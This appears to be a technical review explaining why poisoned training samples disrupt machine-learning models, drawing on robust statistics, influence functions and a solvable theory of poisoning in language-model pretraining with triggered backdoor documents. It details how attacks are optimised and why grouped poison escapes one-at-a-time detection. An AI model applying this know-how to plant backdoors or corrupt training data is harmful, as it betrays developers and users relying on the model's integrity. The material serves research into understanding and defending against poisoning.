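# Why poisoned training samples disrupt machine-learning models: theories from statistics, learning theory and topology

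## What data poisoning does and what an explanation must predict

Data poisoning means changing or adding training samples so that the model trained on them behaves as an adversary wants. The adversary does not need access to the finished model. Developers gather much of their data from the open web, users and hired labellers, and an outsider can add samples through any of these sources. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case involving SpamBayes, an email filter that scores messages by their words. Researchers put words from ordinary mail into messages labelled as spam. After training on these messages, the filter gave ordinary mail higher spam scores.

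*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), traces work on data poisoning back to computer security research around 2006. Researchers first formulated poisoning as an optimisation problem in 2012, and in 2017 they began to target single inputs and to plant hidden responses in neural networks. They have since demonstrated the effect many times, but it is much less clear why some samples do so much damage and others almost none.

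### Training and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled sample z. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the N training samples:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Each sample adds one term to the training loss, and a poisoned sample counts as much as a clean one. Minimizing this loss determines the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where it switches from one answer to another, and poisoning the classifier means moving that boundary.

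A small example starts with 96 clean training samples in the plane, 24 at each corner of a square. The samples at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the label +1, and those at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label −1. The classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and uses its sign as the predicted label. Training minimises the squared difference between score and label. On the clean data the solution is w = (1, 0), which makes the vertical axis the decision boundary and classifies every sample correctly.

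Now four samples are added at a point (p, p) on the diagonal, all with the wrong label −1. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives w₁ − w₂ = 1 for every p, and w₁ + w₂ = (12 − p)/(12 + p²). The sum w₁ + w₂ is also the model's score at the corner (1, 1). When p exceeds 12, this score is negative, and the model misclassifies 24 clean samples at (1, 1) and 24 more at the opposite corner.

| Four added samples | Tilt of the boundary | Clean samples misclassified |
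|---|---|---|
| none | 0° | 0 of 96 |
| at (3, 3), label −1 | 22° | 0 of 96 |
| at (20, 20), label −1 | 46° | 48 of 96 |
| at (20, 20), label +1 | 41° | 0 of 96 |

An adversary needs fewer samples if they lie farther out. Making the two corners change sides takes more than 48/p samples at (p, p), which means seventeen at (3, 3) but only three at (20, 20). The four samples in the last row of the table carry the label that the clean rule would give them, yet they still tilt the line by 41°, because squared loss penalises a score of 20 where the label is 1. No corner changes sides, but a new input at (0.5, 1) does. A support vector machine would have left the line upright, because its loss is zero for any sample well on the correct side. So even in two dimensions, the damage depends on where the samples lie, how many there are and which loss the learner minimises.

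### Three kinds of poisoning and how researchers measure them

Cinà and colleagues classify attacks by the adversary's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In their illustration, a few added samples rotate the boundary of a street-sign classifier, much as in the table above, until it classifies stop signs as speed limits. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on particular, unmodified inputs, for example by bending the boundary around one stop sign and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the adversary has added to some training samples together with a label of the adversary's choice. Goldblum and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which the trigger, a small yellow sticker, caused a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign. The simplest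 triggers add a fixed pattern, so that an input x becomes x + αv, where v is the direction of the trigger in input space and α is its strength. This formula is a poor description of other triggers, such as those that warp the image or put sunglasses on a face.

Papers use different terms for poisoning attacks. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the older computer-security terms "availability attacks", which reduce a model's overall usefulness, and "integrity attacks", which implant particular behaviours such as backdoors. In work on language models, "poisoning" often means implanting a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest form of poisoning as adding a trigger to training samples and changing their labels, which leaves the model behaving normally on clean data.

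Three numbers recur in the experiments:

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the adversary's answer.
- The poison fraction, ε = m/N, is the share of the N training samples that are poisoned, with m for their number.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on clean test data. A good targeted attack or backdoor barely changes that accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test misses the attack.

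In clean-label poisoning every sample keeps a correct label, and the adversary changes only the input, usually by too little for a person to notice. A theory of poisoning must therefore explain more than how a model learns from wrong labels. Clean-label attacks also make poison fractions harder to compare, since some indiscriminate ones on neural networks slightly alter nearly every training image. Cinà and colleagues find it unsurprising that an adversary with that much control succeeds, but success with a small poison fraction ε is puzzling.

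### Poisoning as a nested problem

An adversary who wants the most harmful samples faces one optimisation inside another. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned samples and V for a set of ordinary inputs on which the model should fail. For indiscriminate poisoning the problem is

choose P to maximise L(V; θ*(P)), where θ*(P) = argmin over θ of the training loss on D ∪ P.

Here L is the loss on V. The inner line represents the victim's training run, and the outer line represents the adversary's choice. For targeted poisoning and backdoors, the outer line changes so that the adversary minimises the loss on ordinary inputs plus the loss on the chosen inputs, with the adversary's answer counted as correct. Goldblum and colleagues regard every other way of making poisons as a rough way of solving this problem.

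The problem is hard because P enters the outer line only through the trained model. To learn whether moving one poisoned sample would help, the adversary has to know how the trained parameters would respond. Calculating this exactly requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Cinà and colleagues note that the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory with the square.

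Researchers therefore take shortcuts, each based on a guess about how poisoning works. In feature collision, the adversary looks for a training sample that is close to the target in the network's representation, the vector of internal activations the network computes for an input. The guess is that this closeness will lead the model to give the target the sample's label. In gradient matching, the adversary looks for samples that push the parameters in the direction the adversary wants. How well these methods work is evidence about the guesses behind them. Feature collision does well when the victim keeps the representation fixed and trains only a last layer on top of it, but Cinà and colleagues report that it fails completely when training also updates the representation. Closeness in the representation can therefore be only part of the explanation, since training can change the representation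 itself.

Solving the nested problem produces a list of samples that harms one architecture, trained on one dataset with one schedule. The list does not explain the harm, because it does not identify which property of the samples causes it. The results also transfer poorly. Goldblum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which many published attacks weakened when the victim changed the architecture, the optimiser or the data augmentation (the random crops and flips applied to training images), even though the attackers had full knowledge of the system. Someone who understood the cause could have predicted which of these changes would weaken an attack.

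### Four things to predict before training

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) collects the questions that analysts ask about a model after it has been poisoned, such as how many poisoned samples the training set contains and how close a given sample lies to the decision boundary. A theory should use the data, the learning method and ε to predict, before anyone trains on the poisoned data, which samples will do harm, how many the adversary needs, which models are susceptible, and whether the effect carries over from one model to another.

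The closest thing to such a forecast for deep networks concerns the targets of an attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They used gradient matching at ε = 1% to try to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and made eight attempts for each image-class pair. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack worked every time for 58.67% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

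To tell easy targets from hard ones, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured each test image's ergodic prediction accuracy, the share of correct predictions across all networks and epochs. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on those with the highest scores and 93.83% on those with the lowest. Because this measure covers the whole of training, it can reveal differences that the finished network's confidence does not show. In two groups of planes, both classified with more than 99% average confidence at the end of training, attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time on the group with higher ergodic accuracy and 90.5% on the other.

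The score does help predict which targets are vulnerable, but less well than the contrast between extremes suggests. Across 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching. Clean networks already misclassify some low-scoring images most of the time, which leaves the adversary little to do. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, low scores no longer reliably marked the more vulnerable targets. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 65.6% of attempts against the highest-scoring images and 25.0% against the lowest-scoring. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes the course of training too noisy to use. The method also requires a lot of training on clean data first, and it identifies vulnerable targets, whereas the first requirement for a theory concerns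 the training samples that do the harm.

The number of samples the adversary needs also depends on the target. For images of dogs, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% reduced the success rate from 96.3% to 26.3% on the steadiest images, but only from 98.8% to 66.2% on the least steady. Xu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on ε without running any attack. They take one gradient step from the clean parameters, just large enough to produce the adversary's answer on the target, then apply an earlier theorem on how much poison it takes to make given parameters a stationary point of training. The bound should be higher where attacks are harder. When they compared the hardest and easiest poison classes for each of the ten kinds of image, the bound was higher for the hardest class in eight cases, but lower for dogs and horses. Meeting the bound is necessary for an attack to succeed but does not guarantee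 success.

For language models, what matters may be the number of poisoned documents rather than their fraction of the training set. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites a finding that the number needed stays nearly constant regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

The sharpest known contrast in susceptibility is between simple and deep models. Small amounts of indiscriminate poison can badly damage support vector machines and other linear classifiers, but Cinà and colleagues left open whether such attacks seriously harm deep networks in practical settings. For these attacks, the evidence leans towards more flexible models being harder to corrupt, even though they can fit stranger data. For backdoors, flexibility may well help the adversary, since a network with spare capacity can learn the trigger without losing accuracy elsewhere. A theory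 has to account for both effects of flexibility. Direct comparisons are still scarce, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves to future work whether greater representational capacity changes susceptibility.

Transfer is the hardest of the four to characterize because the reports conflict. An adversary who cannot see the victim's model can craft poisons on a surrogate, a stand-in trained on similar data, and hope that they work on the real one. Goldblum and colleagues describe two attacks that succeeded this way against Google's commercial AutoML service. They also report that feature-collision attacks are brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings are unknown, and Xu and colleagues report a severe drop in performance for attacks built on surrogates. Cinà and colleagues report that poisons transfer better when surrogate and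 victim are of similar complexity, but this leaves open how similar they must be and which aspect of complexity matters.

### What the surveys leave out

The two broad surveys of the field mostly discuss how to improve attacks and defences. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* identifies two obstacles to research on attacks: unrealistic assumptions about the adversary and the computation needed to solve the nested problem. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* lists six open problems for attacks that alter only the training data: speed, limited knowledge of the dataset, less visible changes to images, fair comparison, robustness to the victim's training settings, and broader goals. Solving all six would give stronger attacks and cleaner benchmarks, but might not explain why a given sample works.

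*Backdoor Learning* (2020) calls the questions of how backdoors form and how triggers activate them "the holy grail problems" of the subject, and says that existing work had not carefully studied what happens inside a model when the trigger appears. Later work has given partial answers, mostly for models simple enough to solve analytically. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) derives how the weights of a linear regression align with a poison signal. It acknowledges that the theory does not extend to deep architectures, although its experiments on them gave strong results.

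The clearest call for a statistical explanation comes from a research paper, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), which treats poisoning as a problem about random samples. Its authors knew of no analysis of phase transitions, the critical doses at which an attack abruptly starts to work. They ask under what conditions the poison fraction puts no fixed limit on the success rate. They also speculate that a poisoned sample might sit at a cusp, a sharp point in a surface that later layers of the network turn into a true singularity. This idea is closer to a topological explanation than any of the open problems listed in the surveys.

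## How a small poisoned fraction moves a trained model

Statisticians had a theory of corrupted data decades before anyone poisoned a neural network. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a contamination model in which each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

In data poisoning, the adversary chooses Q, and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. Robust statistics, which grew out of Huber's work, studies how far Q can move an estimate.

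Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, whose mean and median are both 0. If 1% of the data is poison placed at 10, the mean moves to 0.1. If the poison is placed at 1,000, the mean moves to 10, and there is no upper limit. The median depends only on how many points lie on each side of it. If a fraction ε of the data is poison placed far to the right, the median is the x that solves (1 − ε)Φ(x) = 1/2, where Φ(x) is the share of clean points below x. The median moves by about 0.013 when ε is 1% and by about 0.14 when ε is 10%, however far out the poison lies.

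The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest poison fraction that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, since one point is enough in any finite sample, and one half for the median. Poisoning 49% of the data can move the median of a standard normal distribution from 0 to only about 2.1, but at 50% the adversary can put it anywhere.

The mean minimises squared distance, so a point's pull on it grows with distance, while the median minimises absolute distance, so every point pulls equally hard. Breakdown points describe a worst case in which poisoned points can be arbitrarily far away, which pixel values and text do not allow. For a trained model, it is more useful to know how far a small poisoned fraction ε moves the parameters.

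### The shift in the parameters

Write L_P(θ) for the average loss on clean data and L_Q(θ) for the average loss on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimises

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ).

Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss. The derivation uses two quantities, both evaluated at θ₀:

- H = ∇²L_P(θ₀) is the Hessian of the clean loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves upward in each direction.
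- g = ∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀) is the poison gradient minus the clean gradient. The clean gradient is zero at θ₀, so g is the pull of the poison alone.

Suppose training on the mixture ends at θ₀ + δ, where the gradient of L_ε is zero. For small δ the clean data contribute a gradient of about Hδ and the poison adds about εg. Setting Hδ + εg = 0 gives

δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

The mean and the median are special cases. For the mean, with loss ½(x − θ)², H is 1 and poison at 10 gives g = −10, so 1% poison moves the estimate by exactly 0.1. For the median of a standard normal distribution, H is about 0.80 and g is −1, so the shift is about 1.25ε. At ε = 10%, this approximation gives 0.125, slightly below the exact shift of 0.14.

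The clean loss is flat at θ₀, so a small step away from θ₀ changes it only to second order:

L_P(θ₀ + δ) − L_P(θ₀) ≈ ½δᵀHδ = (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹g.

The model's output f(x; θ) on one chosen input x is generally not flat there, and it changes to first order:

f(x; θ₀ + δ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −ε ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀH⁻¹g.

Cutting ε tenfold therefore cuts the effect on the chosen input tenfold, but the damage to the clean loss a hundredfold. If an adversary can raise the clean loss by at most b, the output can change by as much as √(2b aᵀH⁻¹a), where a is the gradient of the output. If a is a unit vector in a direction where the clean loss has curvature 0.01, a rise of 0.0001 in the clean loss allows the output to change by up to 0.14. In a direction with curvature 1, the same rise allows a change of only 0.014. Poison is most effective in directions where the clean data vary little, and Gaussian models of triggers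 make this exact for linear classifiers.

Poisoning can pass accuracy checks partly because sampling error can easily hide an effect of order ε². A test on 10,000 images, for example, measures an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Even a small shift in the decision boundary can misclassify a target close to it. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often on images that clean networks often misclassified during training.

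The approximation requires the poison to be weak as well as rare. In the earlier example of 96 clean samples at the corners of a square, four wrongly labelled samples at (3, 3) lower the score at the corner (1, 1) from 1 to 0.43, but the formula gives 0.04. With the four samples at (20, 20), the true score is −0.02 and the formula gives −32.6. The formula overestimates the drop because it uses only the curvature of the clean loss, while samples that far out add a great deal of curvature. Once the line has tilted enough to fit them, they no longer move it.

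### Influence functions

If Q is a single training sample z, the same calculation gives the influence function of z, a first-order estimate of how the model changes when z gains weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted this idea from 1970s robust statistics to modern machine learning. Increasing the weight of z by a small amount w moves the parameters by about −wH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ). Removing z from N samples corresponds to w = −1/N, so the formula estimates, without retraining, how removing z would change the parameters.

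Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a sample has more influence if the model fits it badly and if it points in a direction in which the other samples vary little. They compared their influence estimates with the results of retraining on images of handwritten digits. The two matched closely for logistic regression on 55,000 images. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential samples.

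Koh and Liang also used influence functions to find harmful changes to training images. Their classifier distinguished dogs from fish and was trained on 1,800 images. It used the Inception v3 network, and training adjusted only the last layer. For each of the 591 test images it classified correctly, they tried to reverse the answer by making imperceptible changes to training images. Changing one training image, 0.06% of the training set, reversed the answer for 57% of the test images. Changing two reversed it for 77%, and changing ten reversed it for all but one.

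The changes pushed training images in directions of low variance, as expected from the factor H⁻¹. They were less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about as large as that distance when measured in the network's representation, so spectral tests on the representation might detect them. The result is good evidence for the formula, but the conditions were favourable because only the last layer was trained, which makes the loss convex and keeps the representation fixed.

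### Where the estimates fail

Influence functions become much less reliable when the whole network is trained. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough to compute H exactly, which ruled out errors from approximating its inverse. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, even the effects they measured by retraining were noisy, which makes it harder to tell a bad estimate from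 a bad measurement. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

In the network without weight decay, the loss did not curve at all in some direction, so H was singular and had no inverse. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the resulting number estimates how an existing network would change to fit one sample better or worse while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. That differs from the effect of retraining, and the difference matters for poisoning because a victim who trains from scratch has no existing network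 to stay close to. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same approximation for language models.

Estimating the influence of a group of samples introduces further errors, and poisoned samples usually come in groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual ones on real datasets, even when the predictions were far off in size. It also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the estimates for linear models by adding a second-order term.

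Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *Rescaled Influence Functions* why the ordinary estimate is often too small when a model has about as many parameters as samples, or more. Removing a sample also removes its contribution to H, but the ordinary estimate leaves H unchanged. For logistic regression, they correct this by dividing each influence by 1 − h, where h is the sample's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in the sample's direction that comes from the sample itself. On image, email and sound data, the corrected estimates were close to the true effects. They also added a mislabeled image to the training set of a classifier for trucks and cars. The ordinary estimate understated how much this image changed the model, and the corrected estimate was much closer.

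The correction still treats samples one at a time. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that it stays close to an estimate that is more accurate but takes more computation, if different samples act in nearly unrelated directions. Poisoned samples that reinforce one another break this condition. The four samples at (20, 20) are identical, and removing any one of them raises the score at (1, 1) by only 0.01, because the other three keep the line tilted. The four corrected influences add up to 0.04, but removing all four samples raises the score by 1.02. A defender who examined them one at a time would conclude that each was nearly harmless.

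### Influence without an inverse Hessian

Training starts from random parameters and uses samples in a random order, so the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to predict how the whole distribution of outputs across these models depends on the data. It identifies samples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean, and an estimate of the average effect would miss such changes. It also shows that ordinary influence functions arise as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming a convex loss. This gives some reason to expect influence functions to produce useful estimates for deep networks, even though the classical derivation does not apply to them.

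Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They sample many parameter settings around the trained model, favouring those with low training loss, and measure how the losses on two samples vary together:

influence of z on z′ = −Cov(ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(z′; θ)).

If the parameter settings that fit z well also fit z′ well, the covariance between the two losses is positive, and giving z more weight lowers the loss on z′. Near an ordinary minimum, the sampled settings are roughly Gaussian, with covariance proportional to H⁻¹, and the formula reduces to the classical one. The covariance between the losses still exists when H is singular. Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by continuing training with added noise and a term that pulls the parameters back towards their original values.

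Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method by retraining small image networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. It performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image networks, but the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models they timed. Random subsets are an easier test than poisoned samples, since an adversary can choose samples that reinforce each other.

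To test three methods that approximate H, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without the training text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether the methods ranked that text as influential. On average the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and the setting. For a poisoned model, a high influence score is therefore a reason to investigate a sample, but does not prove that the sample did the harm.

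### A power law that smooth theory excludes

These methods all try to attribute an effect to individual samples. The claim that damage grows as ε² is about the poison as a whole, and researchers can check it by training models at several poison fractions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) does this for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict text.

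They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, similar in design to the open OLMo models. The training data were web documents with poisoned documents inserted. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was either gibberish or French. ε is the poisoned share of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, then evaluated both on the same clean text.

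Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the trigger worked. They measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

When Δ is small, it nearly equals the rise in clean loss, so the derivation above predicts that Δ grows as ε². Instead, they found an approximate power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a. The exponent changed during training, and at the end of the planned schedule it was higher for larger models.

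In the usual smooth theory, the clean loss generically rises as ε², where ε is the poisoned fraction, so the theory cannot generically give any other exponent. Suppose the clean and poison losses are analytic near the clean optimum θ₀, meaning that a power series describes each of them exactly there, and that θ₀ is nondegenerate, meaning that the clean loss curves upward in every direction. Then, for small ε, the new minimum θ_ε is an analytic function of ε, and so the clean loss at θ_ε is a power series in whole powers of ε. The linear term is zero because the clean loss is flat at θ₀. The ε² term is positive unless g, the gradient of the poison loss at θ₀, is zero, in which case the poison does not move the parameters.

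If training stops before the clean optimum, or if the evaluation text differs from the training text, the clean loss may have a nonzero gradient at θ₀. That gradient adds a linear term but no fractional power. A truly fractional exponent means one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Heavy tails and clipping

Halder and colleagues propose a mechanism with the same trade-off as choosing between a mean and a median. Suppose a learner estimates a mean from heavy-tailed data, where the probability of a value above t falls only as t^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller. To limit the effect of outliers, the learner clips every value at a threshold τ.

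Clipping at a threshold τ removes some of the clean signal, which causes an error of order τ^(−(q−1)). Each poisoned sample can still contribute as much as τ, so a poisoned fraction ε causes an error of order ετ. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, and they balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), where both are of order ε^(1−1/q). The excess loss is the square of the error, so it grows as ε^(2−2/q). The exponent is fractional because the best threshold depends on ε, whereas a fixed threshold would give only whole powers.

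They then solve a linear regression model with d input coordinates and N samples. Each sample has one nonzero coordinate, chosen at random. The clean samples have heavy-tailed sizes, and the poisoned samples have labels shifted in proportion to τ. The regression clips each sample's contribution at the best threshold. The exponent depends on the ratio φ = d/N, which determines how much clean data each coordinate receives.

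If φ goes to zero before ε does, each coordinate receives many clean samples, which dilute the poisoned ones, so the calculation is the same as for the mean. The excess loss behaves like (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)² and, at the best threshold, grows as ε^(2−2/q).

If φ stays fixed as ε shrinks, each coordinate receives only a few samples. Most coordinates get no poison, but a proportion of about ε/φ get a poisoned sample and have too little clean data to outweigh it. The squared error on each of these coordinates is of order τ², so the excess loss behaves like τ^(−q) + ετ². This is smallest near τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)), where it is of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

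| Setting | Exponent | Exponent for q = 4 | Reduction in damage when ε falls tenfold (q = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, nondegenerate optimum | 2 | 2 | 100-fold |
| Ample data for every coordinate | 2 − 2/q | 3/2 | about 32-fold |
| Fixed ratio of coordinates to samples | q/(q + 2) | 2/3 | about 4.6-fold |

For q above about 1.24, making the poison rarer therefore protects the model much less when data is scarce than when it is plentiful. Below that value, the order of the two exponents reverses. Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the amount of data per coordinate fell.

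### The hypothesis about language models

The results for the regression model are proved, but their application to language models is a hypothesis. A language model has no explicit clipping threshold, and Halder and colleagues suggest that training time has the same effect. Gradient descent converges quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly in flat ones. After training time T, the distance moved in a direction with curvature λ is proportional to (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. This is close to 1/λ if gradient descent has nearly converged in that direction and close to T if it has barely begun to. Training time therefore clips 1/λ at about T. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal in flat directions, but also lets more poison accumulate there.

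For this to work, the loss must behave like a quadratic function near a late checkpoint. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Halder and colleagues report that quadratic approximations predict the pre-training loss over windows of up to 10% of training. The values of 1/λ must also have a heavy tail, meaning the model has many extremely flat directions. These are hard to measure because standard methods resolve only the sharpest directions. Halder and colleagues developed a method for measuring the flat directions and found evidence of a heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model they had trained on 3 billion tokens.

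The least secure assumption concerns T. In the case they propose for larger models, the damage is approximately

εB(T)I(T) + ½ε²I(T)²,

where B is the clean signal still to be learned, which falls as T^(−β), and I is the accumulated effect of the poison, which grows as T^γ. The two terms balance when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and along that curve the damage grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)). At any fixed T, however, the formula contains only ε and ε². If both coefficients are positive, its slope on a logarithmic plot lies between 1 and 2 and changes with ε.

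The experiments vary the poison fraction ε but keep the training time T fixed. Halder and colleagues derive the fractional law by assuming that T was close to the balance point. Over a limited range of ε, a mixture of linear and quadratic damage could look much like this law. Such a mixture could not explain an exponent below 1, but neither could their fixed-T formula for smaller models, which also adds a positive linear term to a quadratic one. Lengthening training as ε fell would test the law more directly. Halder and colleagues also expect the exponent to change at very small ε, where some directions may have too little clean data to outweigh a poisoned sample. Their measured law therefore cannot safely be extrapolated to the much smaller poison fractions used in backdoor attacks.

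## Which datasets and trigger directions make linear classifiers vulnerable

For a linear classifier, the Hessian H depends mainly on how much the data vary in each direction. Anyone with the clean data can therefore estimate in which directions poison would do the most damage, without running an attack.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four leading indiscriminate attacks against support vector machines and logistic regression on seven datasets. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. Adding poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean ones raised a support vector machine's error by 2.4 percentage points on handwritten 1s and 7s and by 31.9 points on the Enron email collection. The digits might be inherently robust, or a better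 attack on them might exist. To find out, Suya and colleagues calculated the effect of the best possible attack in a model simple enough to solve.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

In this model each input is a single number. Suppose that inputs labelled −1 are normally distributed with mean −2, and inputs labelled +1 with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Training sets the position of the boundary and which side is classified as +1 by minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is the label and the score is the distance from the boundary, positive on the +1 side and negative on the other. The adversary can place poisoned samples anywhere between −u and u, with either label.

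Suya and colleagues prove that an optimal attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels. A sample at u with the label −1 adds about 1 + u to the loss of the correct classifier and nothing to the loss of a reversed one. On the clean data, the average loss is 0.08 for the correct classifier and 3.00 for the reversed one. Training therefore produces the reversed classifier once ε(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. At 3% poison, this happens when u exceeds about 96, and the error jumps from 2.3% to 97.7%. With any smaller u, the poison can only shift the boundary, and the error stays below 2.4%.

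Moving the class means in to −1 and 1 lowers the required u from 96 to 53. Doubling the standard deviation instead lowers it to 88. An adversary therefore benefits when the classes are close together, when each class has a large spread, and when there is room to place extreme samples. The sudden jump occurs partly because the model allows only the weights 1 and −1. A real linear classifier can also shrink its weight gradually, a case that Suya and colleagues leave to future work.

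To measure the same three properties in data with many dimensions, they project everything onto w, the weight vector of the clean classifier:

- Separability, Sep, is the distance between the two class means of w·x.
- Within-class spread, SD, is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, with each class weighted by its size.
- Projected constraint size, Size, is the largest value of w·x that a poisoned sample can have minus the smallest. Limits on the inputs, such as a fixed range of pixel values, determine it.

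For the hinge loss, they then obtain a bound on the damage from any attack:

error of the poisoned model ≤ (clean model's loss on clean data) + ε(1 + Size).

The proof compares the clean and poisoned models on the poisoned training set. Training picks the poisoned model because its total loss is no higher than the clean model's. The clean model's total is its loss on the clean data plus ε times its loss on the poison. If the clean model's decision boundary passes through the permitted region, its loss on any permitted sample is at most 1 + Size. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, the clean model's total also bounds the poisoned model's error.

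High separability and low spread reduce the first term because they leave most clean samples far from the boundary. A small constraint size reduces the second term. But the bound is often too loose to be useful. At 3% poison, the second term alone exceeds 1 when the constraint size is above about 32, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Seven benchmark datasets

Multiplying w by a constant changes all three measures without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Higher values of either should mean less damage. These are their results for support vector machines at 3% poison:

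| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data on income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron email, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

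The ratios clearly distinguish the three robust datasets from the two versions of Enron, but clean error does not. The classifier for Adult makes many mistakes on clean data, but poisoning adds few more. Suya and colleagues made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of samples nearest the boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as vulnerable.

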